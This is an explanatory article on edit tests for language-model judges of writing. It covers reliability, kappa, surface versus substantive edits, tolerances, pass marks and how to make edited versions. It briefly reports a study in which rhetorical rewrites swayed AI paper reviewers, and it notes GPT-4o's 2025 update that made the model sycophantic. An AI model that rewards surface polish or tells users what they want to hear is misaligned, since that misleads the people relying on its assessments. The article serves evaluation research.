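# Testing whether language model evaluations of writing track quality or surface edits

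## How language models judge writing, and what an edit test can show

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to write in response to a request. People increasingly use these programs to judge writing. Teachers use them to mark essays, conference organizers use them to review research papers, and many other people paste in a draft and ask what is wrong with it. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge.

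An edit test changes a text in one controlled way and compares a judge's verdicts on the two versions. Suppose the judge is asked to rate the strength of an argument. If correcting the spelling raises the rating, the judge is responding to something besides the argument. Deleting the best piece of evidence should lower the rating, and if it doesn't, the judge has failed to detect that the argument is weaker.

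### What a judge receives and what it returns

Along with the text, a judge usually receives an instruction that names the quality to assess (the criterion) and often a rubric, which lists criteria and describes each score level. The criterion determines which features of the text should affect the score. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, describe a scorer they built for a test of personal and professional skills. One question concerns two friends, Kendra and Alex, who lead a group project and clash over Kendra's strict schedule. Students explain how the pair could have planned better with the group, and the scorer rates the answers from 1 to 5 for signs of collaboration. Spelling and grammar should not count, so in principle an answer full of typos can earn a 5. In a writing exam, the same typos should lower the mark. Testing specialists call the quality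 a test should measure its "construct", and anything that should not influence the mark "construct-irrelevant".

The simplest output a judge can give is a score. New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, used an automated scorer to mark its national literacy writing assessment in the first round of 2026. The scorer gives each piece of writing a mark from 0 to 4 on four criteria: Accuracy (grammar, spelling, punctuation), Content (the ideas and their development), Language (word choice, sentence variety, fit to the audience) and Structure (how the ideas flow) (Dong and Darr, *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, 2026). According to ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), it runs on DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model of an older type than those behind chatbots. It learned to score from essays that people had already marked, whereas a chat model would get a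 written instruction.

A judge can also make a pairwise judgment, choosing the better of two texts. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, has its judges make a long series of these choices, then uses an algorithm to place every piece of writing on a single scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory in the 1920s. The company reports in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that people and language models are both better at pairwise judgment than at scoring against a rubric, and it recommends that schools give AI 90% of the choices.

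The remaining kind of judgment is written comments, which are the kind most chatbot users meet. Markly, a tool from Singapore's Education Ministry, gives detailed feedback on essays, which students use to improve their work (Tushara, 2026, *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*). The AAAI-26 conference added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (King and Worthington, 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants mostly found those AI reviews useful, but complained of excessive length and of trouble telling serious problems from trivial ones. Language models can also give reviewers feedback on their reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a trial in which 27% of reviewers who got automated feedback revised their reviews.

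Developers also use judges on the output of other language models. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) note in *Judge Reliability Harness* that AI benchmarks now rely widely on judges, because human graders are expensive and hard to find in sufficient numbers. Judges have greater consequences in training, where their scores can serve as the reward and the model learns to produce whatever raises them.

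The freedom given to AI judges varies widely. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exam regulator Ofqual, Williamson explains that AI is not allowed to be the only marker of a regulated qualification in England. Ofqual does encourage work on using AI to check human marking.

### Reliability and validity

Two old ideas from educational testing, reliability and validity, help to identify what can go wrong when a language model judges writing. Marking is reliable if the same work gets the same mark when it is submitted twice, and valid if the mark measures the quality it should measure.

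Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who both work for No More Marking, illustrate the difference in *The black box of AI assessment* with an AI that measures only essay length. This judge is perfectly reliable, because it gives the same essay the same score every time. Its scores would probably also agree fairly well with those of human markers, because students with more to say tend to write more. But it would be useless as a measure of writing, and harmful once people found out how it worked. Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that if an AI rewards long-windedness, teachers will end up teaching it. A language model trained to score well with this judge would learn to be long-winded much faster.

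Chat models are not automatically reliable either. Older scoring engines always return the same mark for the same answer. Generative models may not, and Williamson warns that this may surprise people who expect a machine to be consistent even when it is wrong. Pairwise judgments can also depend on the order of the two texts. No More Marking had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, make 398 choices among 48 children's stories, and then swapped the order within each pair. The model reversed 23% of its decisions. Human judges show hardly any such effect. In the company's database of 37 million human choices, the text on the left won 51% of the time. Models have advanced a long way since then, but the example shows why a tester has to know how much a judge's decisions vary on unchanged texts before interpreting its response to changed ones.

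### Why agreement with human markers cannot settle the matter

The usual evidence that a judge is valid is that its marks agree with human marks, but this evidence is weaker when most scripts have the same human mark. On one of the New Zealand tasks, the scorer gave exactly the human mark for Content on 83.5% of 8,686 scripts. Human markers had given 6,724 of those scripts a 3, so a program that gave every script a 3 would have matched the human mark 77% of the time. It would have come within one point of the human mark 95% of the time.

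Researchers therefore prefer a statistic that discounts lucky agreement, the quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays to which the human gave mark $i$ and the machine gave mark $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, and $N$ is the number of possible marks. The weights make a disagreement of two points count four times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0, so the program that always awards a 3 scores 0. The New Zealand scorer averages 0.763 across its criteria, which is good.

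Kappa cannot show which of two correlated qualities a judge responds to. Students with good ideas mostly write good prose, so a judge that responds to only one of the two will still agree with people who care about both.

A judge that ranks stories by prose alone could still agree with people on most pairs of stories. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that two human judges choose the same story about 85% of the time, and that their AI judges agree with the humans about 82–83% of the time. They take this as a sign that the AI broadly values the same things in children's writing as people do. To estimate how often a perfectly consistent judge of prose alone would agree with people, we can assume that human judges give ideas and prose equal weight, that both qualities follow a bell curve, and that they correlate at 0.63, as Dong and Darr found for human marks for Content and Language. (A correlation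 of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match.) Prose then correlates with overall quality at $\sqrt{(1+0.63)/2}$, or about 0.90. Two rankings that correlate at $r$ put a random pair in the same order with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, so the prose judge would agree with a perfectly consistent human on 86% of pairs.

Real humans are less consistent than that. If they agree with one another 85% of the time, the same formula implies a correlation of 0.89 between any two of them, and of 0.94 between each one and the quality they are trying to judge. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.94 and putting the result back into the formula lowers the prose judge's agreement with them to between 82 and 83%.

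That matches the company's figure exactly, but the match is a coincidence, because the assumptions are crude and the 0.63 comes from a different test with different students. The calculation gives no reason to think that No More Marking's judges ignore ideas, but an agreement rate of 82–83% is about what one would see if they did. The company has other evidence, such as the AI's scores rising with the children's age along the expected curve, but prose improves with age too. Christodoulou also reads the largest disagreements between the AI and people after every assessment, and has found that most of them are human errors. She has tried to think of a way to trick the judges into giving an undeserved top mark, and failed. This is closer to the right kind of check, though it is informal.

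Data from New Zealand hint at the problem in a working system. The scorer agrees well with people on each criterion but barely distinguishes Content from Language. Its marks for the two correlate at 0.93, compared with 0.63 for human marks. This gap may overstate the problem. The 0.93 comes from marks rounded to whole numbers, and the correlation before rounding is 0.80. Random errors in human marks also lower their correlation, so some gap would appear even if the machine separated the criteria perfectly. Dong and Darr judge the scorer fit for use and recommend training it further on essays whose quality is deliberately uneven across the criteria.

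Williamson describes a distinction from the older literature on essay scoring between claiming that a system predicts the mark a human would give and claiming that it marks the way a human does. Agreement with human marks on its own supports only the first claim, because it doesn't show how the system arrives at its marks.

### Editing a text instead of comparing different texts

An original and its edited copy (matched versions) are identical except for the edit, so if a judge's verdicts on them differ by more than its verdicts on the same text normally vary, the edit caused the difference. This comparison avoids the problems of using existing essays that have strong ideas in poor prose, or the reverse. Such essays are rare, and they differ from other essays in length, vocabulary, choice of examples and many other ways. Somebody would also have to grade their ideas without being swayed by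 the prose, which human markers may do badly.

The tester does not need to know the correct mark for either version. This idea comes from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. A programmer may be unable to check by hand that a program computes the sine of 1.234 correctly, but can still check that it returns the same value for $x$ and for $\pi - x$. If the values differ, the program has a bug.

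Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the method to language software with a toolkit called CheckList. They described two kinds of test that don't require the tester to know the correct output. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output and checks that the output stays the same. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should move the output in a known direction and checks that it does not move the other way. They tried both on programs that rate the mood of a message as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not affect the rating, but it changed the label given by Google's commercial product in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive, but with the same product it did so, by more than a small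 tolerance, in 34.6% of cases.

Early automated scorers gave higher marks to essays that repeated their own paragraphs, as Walsh and Ivan recount. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested scorers systematically in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*. They added, deleted and altered up to a quarter of each essay and found that the scores from five systems hardly changed, a fault they call overstability. The opposite fault, oversensitivity, is a large change in score after an edit that should not matter. They object to kappa partly because it doesn't show which of the two faults a scorer has.

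For judges of writing, an invariance test uses a surface edit, which doesn't change how well the text meets the criterion. A directional test uses a substantive edit, which makes the text better or worse on that criterion. Neither test is much use alone. For example, a program that gives every text a 3 passes every invariance test. Dev and colleagues therefore build both into their tool, which generates some rewrites that keep the meaning and others that reverse the correct verdict.

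### An example in five versions

The following paragraph, by an imaginary student, argues for a later start to the school day. The criterion is strength of argument.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Our school should start at nine instead of eight. Most students in my year is tired in the first lesson and they dont take much in. Last spring the school tried a nine o'clock start for six weeks, and late arrivals fell from 41 a week to 17. Some parents say a later start makes it hard to get to work on time. But the school could open the library at eight, so younger students would have a place to wait. |
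| Paraphrased | Our school ought to begin at nine, not eight. In my year most people is sleepy during the first lesson and they dont learn a lot. For six weeks last spring we had a nine o'clock start as a trial, and weekly latecomers dropped from 41 to 17. According to some parents, arriving at work on time is difficult with a later start. The school library could open at eight, though, and then the younger students would have somewhere to wait. |
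| Reordered | Last spring the school tried a nine o'clock start for six weeks, and late arrivals fell from 41 a week to 17. Most students in my year is tired in the first lesson and they dont take much in. Some parents say a later start makes it hard to get to work on time. But the school could open the library at eight, so younger students would have a place to wait. Our school should start at nine instead of eight. |
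| Polished | Our school should begin the day at nine rather than eight. Most students in my year are tired during the first lesson and absorb very little. When the school tried a nine o'clock start for six weeks last spring, late arrivals fell from 41 a week to 17. Some parents say that a later start would make it hard to get to work on time; opening the school library at eight, however, would give the younger students a place to wait. |
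| Evidence removed | Our school should start at nine instead of eight. Most students in my year is tired in the first lesson and they dont take much in. Last spring people at the school talked about a nine o'clock start for weeks, and a lot of students liked the idea. Some parents say a later start makes it hard to get to work on time. But the school could open the library at eight, so younger students would have a place to wait. |

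The paraphrase keeps the student's two grammatical errors, because fixing them would also polish the text. The last version replaces the trial and its numbers with a sentence about the idea's popularity. All five versions have 81 words. Cutting the trial without replacing it would have shortened the paragraph by a quarter, and a judge that scored only on length would then have lowered the mark and appeared to detect the missing evidence.

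A judge of argument should give a lower mark to the last version, which has lost its evidence, and the same mark to the other four if the order of the points isn't part of the criterion. A judge of prose would give the polished version a higher mark and see little wrong with the last one. The word counter would give all five the same mark.

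## Deciding which edits should change the judgment

Whether polishing the school-day paragraph should raise its mark depends on the criterion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases a formal definition on this dependence.

They treat a judge as a function $J$ that takes a text $x$ and a criterion $c$ and returns a verdict $J(x,c)$. The correct verdict, which a judge that made no mistakes would return, is $y^*(x,c)$. An edit $T$ turns the text $x$ into $Tx$. It is a surface edit for the criterion $c$ if

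$$y^*(Tx,c) = y^*(x,c)$$

for every text in the collection under test, and a substantive edit if it changes the correct verdict. The judge $J$ appears in neither definition. A tester has to decide what ought to happen before looking at what the judge did.

Chen and colleagues call a judge valid if its verdict stays the same under every surface edit and changes under every substantive one. This definition is too weak for marks, because a judge could raise the mark for argument when the student deleted the evidence and still count as valid. The mark must also move in the same direction as $y^*$.

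### Why neither the type nor the size of an edit decides its class

The table applies five edits to the original school-day paragraph, which has two grammatical errors and one good piece of evidence.

| Edit | How much changes | Criterion: correct English | Criterion: strength of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "is tired" to "are tired" and "dont" to "don't" | Two words | Substantive | Surface |
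| Change "17" to "40", so that late arrivals fell from 41 a week to 40 | One number | Surface | Substantive |
| Replace the trial with a sentence about the idea's popularity | One sentence | Surface | Substantive |
| Paraphrase everything but keep both errors | All five sentences | Surface | Surface |
| Shuffle all the words at random | Only the order | Substantive | Substantive |

The smallest edit in the table ruins the argument, while the paraphrase changes every sentence and leaves the argument intact. Chen and colleagues conclude that counting altered words cannot separate substantive edits from surface ones. Their criterion is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" turns a local finding into a universal one. Deleting a "may" leaves the claim about the same basin but makes it more certain. Both edits are tiny, and both are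 substantive by that criterion. Deletions like this are a hazard for testers because a language model can easily make them when asked to tighten prose.

Whether an edit counts as a surface edit also depends on how finely the scale divides quality. Suppose an essay with three good examples deserves a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and still deserves a 3 after losing one of them. By the definition, deleting the example was a surface edit, although any reader would call it a loss. To test whether a judge detects losses of that size, a tester needs a finer scale or a pairwise judgment between the two versions.

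Finally, someone has to decide $y^*$, because the text doesn't state it. If $y^*$ comes from a language model, the experiment tests one model against another model's judgment. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide which way each edit should move the verdict.

### What honest feedback should leave unchanged

The following six properties seem reasonable things to ask of a judge that gives honest feedback. Most of them need some qualification.

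- An edit that is neutral on the criterion leaves the verdict alone.
- A real improvement moves the verdict up, and real damage moves it down.
- An edit to one quality moves the mark for that quality and no other.
- Swapping the order of two texts does not change which one wins.
- The verdict does not depend on who wrote the text, though the tone of the comments may.
- The reasons the judge gives match what changed in the text.

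Chen and colleagues separately measure $S$, the share of surface edits after which the verdict stays the same, and $R$, the share of substantive edits after which it changes. The program that gives every text a 3 has $S=1$ and $R=0$, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has $S=0$ and $R=1$. Both are useless, but each averages one half, so the average doesn't distinguish them from a mediocre judge that reads the text. Chen and colleagues found that real judges were far better at keeping their verdicts after surface edits than at changing them after substantive ones.

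An improvement should never lower the mark by more than the judge's marks usually vary when it grades the same text repeatedly. Improvements should also raise the mark on average over many texts with room to improve. Requiring every improvement to raise the mark would be too strict, because an essay with full marks can't score higher, and a mathematical proof with two fatal gaps is still invalid after its author closes one.

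Testers can't always require an edit to change only one mark, because qualities of writing depend on one another. If the spelling is so bad that a reader can't recover a sentence, correcting it restores an idea, and the mark for content should rise along with the mark for spelling. Testers can account for this by applying the formal definition to each criterion separately. An edit that is substantive for spelling but surface for content should change only the spelling mark, and an edit that is substantive for both should change both. This is the rule about neutral edits applied to each criterion, but it is worth checking separately because one mark can influence the others when a judge gives several in one reply.

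That may have happened in an experiment on research papers. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite the presentation of 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with instructions to preserve the methods, reported values and findings. Five AI reviewers then scored the results. The overall scores changed, and whether the contribution or soundness score also changed depended on the reviewer. If the rewriting models followed their instructions, neither of those two scores should have changed.

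The order in which two texts are shown is a simpler case, except when the texts are about equally good. A judge forced to choose between them has no right answer, so if its choice reverses when the order is swapped, the tester learns only that the choice was arbitrary. The tester could let the judge declare a tie, or ask in both orders and count a split decision as a tie. Either way, the tester has to track how many ties there are, because a judge that calls every pair a tie never contradicts itself.

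The author's identity may properly affect a judgment in two cases. First, the criterion may refer to the author, as when a teacher asks whether a story is good for a nine-year-old writer. Changing the child's age then changes the question. Second, the author's identity can be evidence for claims the judge can't check. For example, a nurse's account of conditions on a hospital ward is more credible than a stranger's. This is relevant to whether the judge should believe the text, but not to how well the text is argued. In all other cases, the same words judged by the same criterion should get the same verdict.

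A nervous beginner and a professional may need the same faults explained in a different tone and order. But if softening the comments for the beginner means leaving out the worst fault, the assessment has changed even if the mark is the same. One way to check is to see whether another reader can tell from either set of comments roughly how good the text is and what most needs fixing.

An edit test can also check the reasons a judge gives. If removing the trial from the school-day paragraph lowers the mark, the comments should mention the lack of evidence. A complaint about "dont" would be true, but both versions contain that error, so it can't explain the drop. Similarly, if the comments attribute a low mark to grammar, correcting the grammar should raise the mark. A single pair of comments is weak evidence, because most texts have more faults than a judge will mention and it may pick different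 ones on each run. The tester therefore has to compare several runs on each version.

### What the laboratories ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and these include some of the same properties in other words. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models strongly supports the idea that tone may vary but the assessment may not. Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It may choose when and how to share a criticism, but it may not tell white lies, offer empty validation or give deliberately vague answers to placate someone. Anthropic also counts selective emphasis as deception when it creates a false impression, which would cover comments that leave out the worst fault. It endorses the demand that stated reasons be the real ones, since it wants the reasoning Claude shows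 to be the reasoning that drives its behaviour.

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganized the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A judge that gives false reasons for a mark is not being truthful about what it did. A new subsection on context lets earlier conversations inform the model's understanding of what a person wants, which leaves room for adjusting the tone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage criticizing a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy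 and practice.

The early 2025 version covered feedback on people's work. It called for a "firm sounding board" rather than a "sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*. Techyes reported that it also called for the same factual answer however a user phrases the question. That is an invariance property, but it applies to rewording the request, while an edit test rewords the text being evaluated.

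These norms are mainly about sincerity. A judge can be sincere and still be wrong about which features of a text affect its scores. If correct spelling makes an argument seem stronger to the judge, it isn't lying when it says the argument is strong. Only Anthropic's requirement that Claude be calibrated, conveying no more confidence than it has, comes close to covering such errors. If a judge firmly prefers one story, then just as firmly prefers the other when their order is swapped, it was too confident at least once. Neutral edits, separate criteria and the order of texts are matters of accurate measurement rather than sincerity.

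A published norm is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in an earlier edition of the Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear), contrary to the Spec. According to *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted feedback signals. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present a set of tests the company has since built to measure how well its models follow the Spec.

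### Why tiny edits need a tolerance

Some edits are so small that no reader would care about them, but no useful judge could keep its verdict exactly the same after every such edit.

If the sentence saying that late arrivals fell from 41 a week to 17 said 18 instead, no sensible marker would change the mark for argument. But if the number keeps rising by one and the mark stays the same each time, then after 23 steps a paragraph reporting a fall from 41 to 40 gets the same mark as the original, even though it has lost its evidence.

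Let $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the chain of versions. If $J(x_i,c) = J(x_{i+1},c)$ at every step, then $J(x_0,c) = J(x_n,c)$. Philosophers call this pattern the sorites paradox. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking enough grains does. Anyone can turn any text into any other by changing one character at a time, so a judge whose mark never changed after a one-character edit would have to give every text the same mark.

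The definition of a surface edit still holds. If no step had changed the correct verdict, the first and last versions would deserve the same mark. They don't, so some of the steps must have changed the correct verdict very slightly and been wrongly treated as leaving it unchanged.

The remedy is a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. For edits that readers consider negligible, the tester requires only that

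$$|J(x_{i+1},c) - J(x_i,c)| \le \varepsilon.$$

With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ per step, the mark can then move by up to $n\varepsilon$ over $n$ steps. If the correct marks for the two ends of the chain differ by $G$, the tolerance has to be at least $G/n$. Suppose the original paragraph should get 70 out of 100 and the version with 40 late arrivals should get 47. The mark has to fall 23 points in 23 steps, so a tolerance below one point would rule out every judge that marks both ends correctly. A judge that marks in increments of five would need a tolerance of at least five, because its mark has to stay the same at most steps and change by at least five at the others.

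Small changes in score that are harmless one at a time can add up, so the tester should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous version. In their spelling experiment, Walsh and Ivan randomly altered characters in 545 answers to their test of personal and professional skills, raising the share of altered characters five percentage points at a time. The average score fell only from 3.11 out of 5 for the unaltered answers to 2.98 at a 30% error rate, but then dropped to 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%. Spelling isn't supposed to affect scores on this test, but a spelling error is a surface edit there only while a reader can still make out what the student meant. The low scores at the highest error rates are reasonable because those answers look almost like random strings.

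### Why a pass mark makes some verdicts flip

When a judge uses a pass mark, a small change in its score can reverse its decision. Suppose it passes the paragraph when late arrivals fall to 17 and fails it when they fall to 40. If a tester raises the figure from 17 to 40 one student at a time, at some point one more late student turns a pass into a fail. This happens wherever the pass mark lies, even if the judge never makes a mistake. A tester can therefore require a flip rate of zero for edits that change only the surface, but not for small edits that change the content.

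The number of verdicts an edit flips depends on both the judge and how many texts score near the pass mark. If an edit raises every score by a small amount $\delta$, it flips the verdicts on texts that scored less than $\delta$ below the pass mark $\tau$. Their share is about $f(\tau)\,\delta$, where $f(\tau)$ is the share of texts per point of score around the pass mark. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an edit adds one point to every score. The edit flips about 4% of verdicts if the pass mark is at the average, but only about 0.5% if it is 20 points above. The judge is equally susceptible to the edit in both cases, so a flip rate means little to a reader who doesn't know where the pass mark was.

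Changes in presentation can have a large effect on whether a paper reaches a threshold. Li and colleagues made one version of each paper that emphasized the favourable comparisons in its results, and another that played them down. The two versions' overall scores differed by about 0.6 points on average, but the framing changed a paper's probability of getting a "weak accept" by an average of 13 percentage points, which would matter much more to an author.

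Chen and colleagues recommend asking the judge for a graded score and applying the pass mark afterwards. The tester can then see whether a verdict flipped because of a tiny or a large change in score. The tester can also draw a curve for each judge by plotting $S$ against $R$ at every possible pass mark. Chen and colleagues prove that comparing judges at a single pass mark can be misleading, because one judge may appear more sensitive than another at their usual settings and still be less sensitive at every level of invariance.

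### When clarity is part of quality

The main objection to edit tests is that clarity and style are part of good writing. An argument can't persuade readers who can't follow it, and a reader who finds a polished paragraph more convincing isn't necessarily wrong. On this view, a judge that rewards polish is working correctly, and researchers who count this as a fault are assuming what the test was supposed to show.

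Li and colleagues concede that clarity and exposition legitimately matter in a research paper. They are concerned about judgments of scientific merit that change when the science has stayed the same. This suggests scoring the criteria separately, so that polish can raise the mark for clarity without affecting the mark for soundness. If the overall score is a weighted sum of these marks, the tester can calculate how much an edit should change it. For example, if clarity has a weight of 20%, a rewrite that deserves ten more points for clarity and none for anything else should add two points overall. If the judge adds five, the tester needs to explain the extra three.

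Separate marks don't help when an edit that looks like style alters the content, as making a claim more assertive can. Li and colleagues count more assertive wording as presentation if the evidence supports it, and Chen and colleagues count it as a change of substance if the evidence doesn't. The two positions are compatible, but telling the cases apart takes a close reading of the evidence. In Li and colleagues' experiment, automatic checks covered things like citations, mathematics and code, but whether the claims kept their meaning depended on the rewriting model following its instructions. If the model overstated a result, a reviewer was right to lower the mark for soundness.

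The tester can also show the same edit to human readers. One group marks the original and another group marks the edited copy, so that nobody can guess what the experiment is about. The judge's excess movement is then

$$\Delta_{\text{judge}} - \Delta_{\text{readers}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in the mark. If polishing raises the judge's mark for argument by six points and the readers' mark by two, the judge has an excess of four. The two points they share may reflect a real gain, since the polished version could have made the reasoning easier to follow. This comparison answers the objection better than separate marks do, because the tester doesn't have to settle in advance how much clarity is worth.

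The weakness of using human readers as the standard is that they can be wrong too. Neat prose may bias them in the same direction as the judge, and then an excess of zero shows only that the judge shares their bias. The right standard depends on the purpose of the judgment. If an organization wants to know which leaflet will persuade the public, ordinary readers' reactions are close to the correct verdict, whatever caused them. On a test like Walsh and Ivan's, the designers have already decided that spelling doesn't count, so a judge that marks down a misspelled but readable answer is wrong even if every human marker does the same. Many requests for feedback come with no such rule. Someone who asks whether a draft is any good hasn't said how much clarity should count, so the change in careful readers' judgments is probably the best standard available.

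## Making the edited versions and checking them

A tester can use a script or a language model to make the edits that shouldn't change the verdict. A script that follows a fixed rule changes only what the rule covers, but it can't check whether the result still makes sense. A language model can rewrite a whole essay fluently, but it usually makes a few changes that nobody asked for. If one of those changes makes the argument better or worse, a judge is right to change its verdict, but the test counts that as an error.

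### Edits that a script can make

Layout edits are the safest. Dev and colleagues used a language model to add or remove blank lines between paragraphs, insert extra spaces within lines and indent the starts of lines. A script can make the same edits and check that it changed nothing else, by deleting every space and line break from both versions and confirming that the remaining characters are identical. However, merging paragraphs is a substantive edit when the criterion is structure, because a paragraph break marks the start of a new point. Turning prose into bullet points is riskier, because connecting words tend to disappear. For example, without its "But", the sentence about the library in the school-day paragraph no longer reads as an answer to the parents.

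A script can add spelling mistakes by swapping, dropping or doubling letters at random, but some of these mistakes produce real words. For example, swapping two letters turns "tired" into "tried", and the school-day paragraph contains both. Changing a digit is worse, because turning 17 into 47 would mean that late arrivals went up during the trial. The script should leave numbers and names alone and reject any misspelling that appears in a dictionary. Removing mistakes is harder because a simple spell-checker catches "dont" but not "most students is tired", so testers usually ask a language model to do it.

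A script can replace words with synonyms from a thesaurus, but few synonyms are exact. In an essay arguing for a later school start, changing "tired" students to "exhausted" ones strengthens the argument, and changing "some parents say" to "some parents claim" hints that the parents are wrong. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool for rewording questions without changing their meaning. A language model compared 313 originals with their edited copies and judged the meaning unchanged for 100% of formatting edits but only 74% of edits to individual words.

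A script can also shuffle sentences easily. The school-day paragraph has five sentences, which gives 120 possible orders. But the sentence about the library answers the parents' complaint and has to come straight after it, which leaves only 24 orders. The script can keep to these by treating the two sentences as one block. Longer texts have many more links of this kind, such as "this", "the second reason" or a term the writer defines in the first paragraph. A language model can repair the links after shuffling, but it might change something else.

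### Edits that need a language model

To make a full paraphrase, a tester can ask a model to reword the text, or have it translated into another language and back. The most common unintended change is in how certain the text sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that language models often change the certainty of a text when they rephrase it, and that most tend to make it sound more certain. The table shows how this could happen to the school-day paragraph.

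| Original | Paraphrase that keeps the claim | Paraphrase that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Most students in my year is tired in the first lesson | In my year most people is sleepy during the first lesson | Students in my year is sleepy during the first lesson |
| Last spring the school tried a nine o'clock start for six weeks, and late arrivals fell from 41 a week to 17 | For six weeks last spring we had a nine o'clock start as a trial, and weekly latecomers dropped from 41 to 17 | Last spring's six-week trial of a nine o'clock start cut weekly latecomers from 41 to 17 |
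| Some parents say a later start makes it hard to get to work on time | According to some parents, arriving at work on time is difficult with a later start | A later start makes it difficult for parents to arrive at work on time |
| The school could open the library at eight | Opening the library at eight is something the school could do | The school will open the library at eight |

The paraphrases in the right-hand column drop "most", make the trial the cause of the fall, have the student concede the parents' complaint, and turn a suggestion into a settled plan. A judge of argument would have good reason to change its mark. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) offers a simple way to catch such changes, which is to look for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out. If three students in the year are wide awake, the original can still be true, but the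 first paraphrase in the right-hand column can't. Checking for added words would miss most of these changes because they remove something.

Changing the register from casual to formal can accidentally broaden a claim. Formal prose avoids the first person, which students often use to limit what they are claiming. "Most students in my year" easily becomes "most students", which could mean students anywhere.

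Padding is meant to make a text longer without adding content, but a model asked to pad a text tends to use phrases like "as is well known", which is itself a claim. Adding relevant detail is also risky, because it can improve the argument.

Polishing combines several of these edits, and the wording of the request determines how many. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) compares a general request ("Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning.") with narrower ones, including one to fix only the grammar, spelling and punctuation and one to preserve the writer's exact tone. The narrower requests work better for an edit test, but models don't always follow them.

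In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for these cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to fix the grammar, reversed the claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes in content. When told to make only minimal edits, the models still used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own essays, the frequency of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

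### What human readers found in one set of edits

Chen and colleagues had three annotators check their edits, and two of the five kinds of surface edit failed. Each annotator checked all 478 pairs of sentences. The researchers intended 288 of the edits to push a scientific claim beyond its evidence and the other 190 to leave the claim unchanged. The annotators saw the two sentences in random order, together with the evidence, and didn't know which was the original or what kind of edit had produced the other. They had to say which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and quote the words responsible.

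Before collecting any data, Chen and colleagues decided to use a kind of edit only if two annotators, on average, gave the same answer on at least 75% of its items.

| Surface edit | Items | Agreement | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format (lists, bold, headings) | 20 | 1.000 | 20 |
| Register | 55 | 0.976 | 54 |
| Order of clauses | 23 | 0.971 | 22 |
| Padding | 59 | 0.689 | 0 |
| Elaboration (a clause that restates or renames something in the sentence) | 33 | 0.404 | 0 |

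The elaboration figure implies that all three annotators agreed on only four of the 33 items. The threshold uses raw agreement because kappa is misleading when nearly every item gets the same answer. For the register edits, kappa was only 0.324 although the annotators almost never disagreed, so a threshold based on kappa would have excluded one of the cleanest edits.

For 67.4% of the edits in an early batch of 46 that used padding and elaboration, most annotators judged that the edit had changed what the sentence claimed. The model had added phrases such as "as is often observed" and "in practice", which make claims that the evidence doesn't support. Chen and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times, but the problem remained. They then wrote a program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list, and in a new batch of 46 the share fell to 10.9%.

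The annotators still disagreed with one another. One now objected to 32 of the 46 items, and the other two objected to almost none. They disagreed about additions such as changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". Their instructions didn't say whether naming a thing more precisely changes the claim made about it, and Chen and colleagues excluded both kinds of edit instead of settling the question afterwards. They had already dropped a sixth surface edit, adding hedges, after realizing that a hedge changes the strength of a claim.

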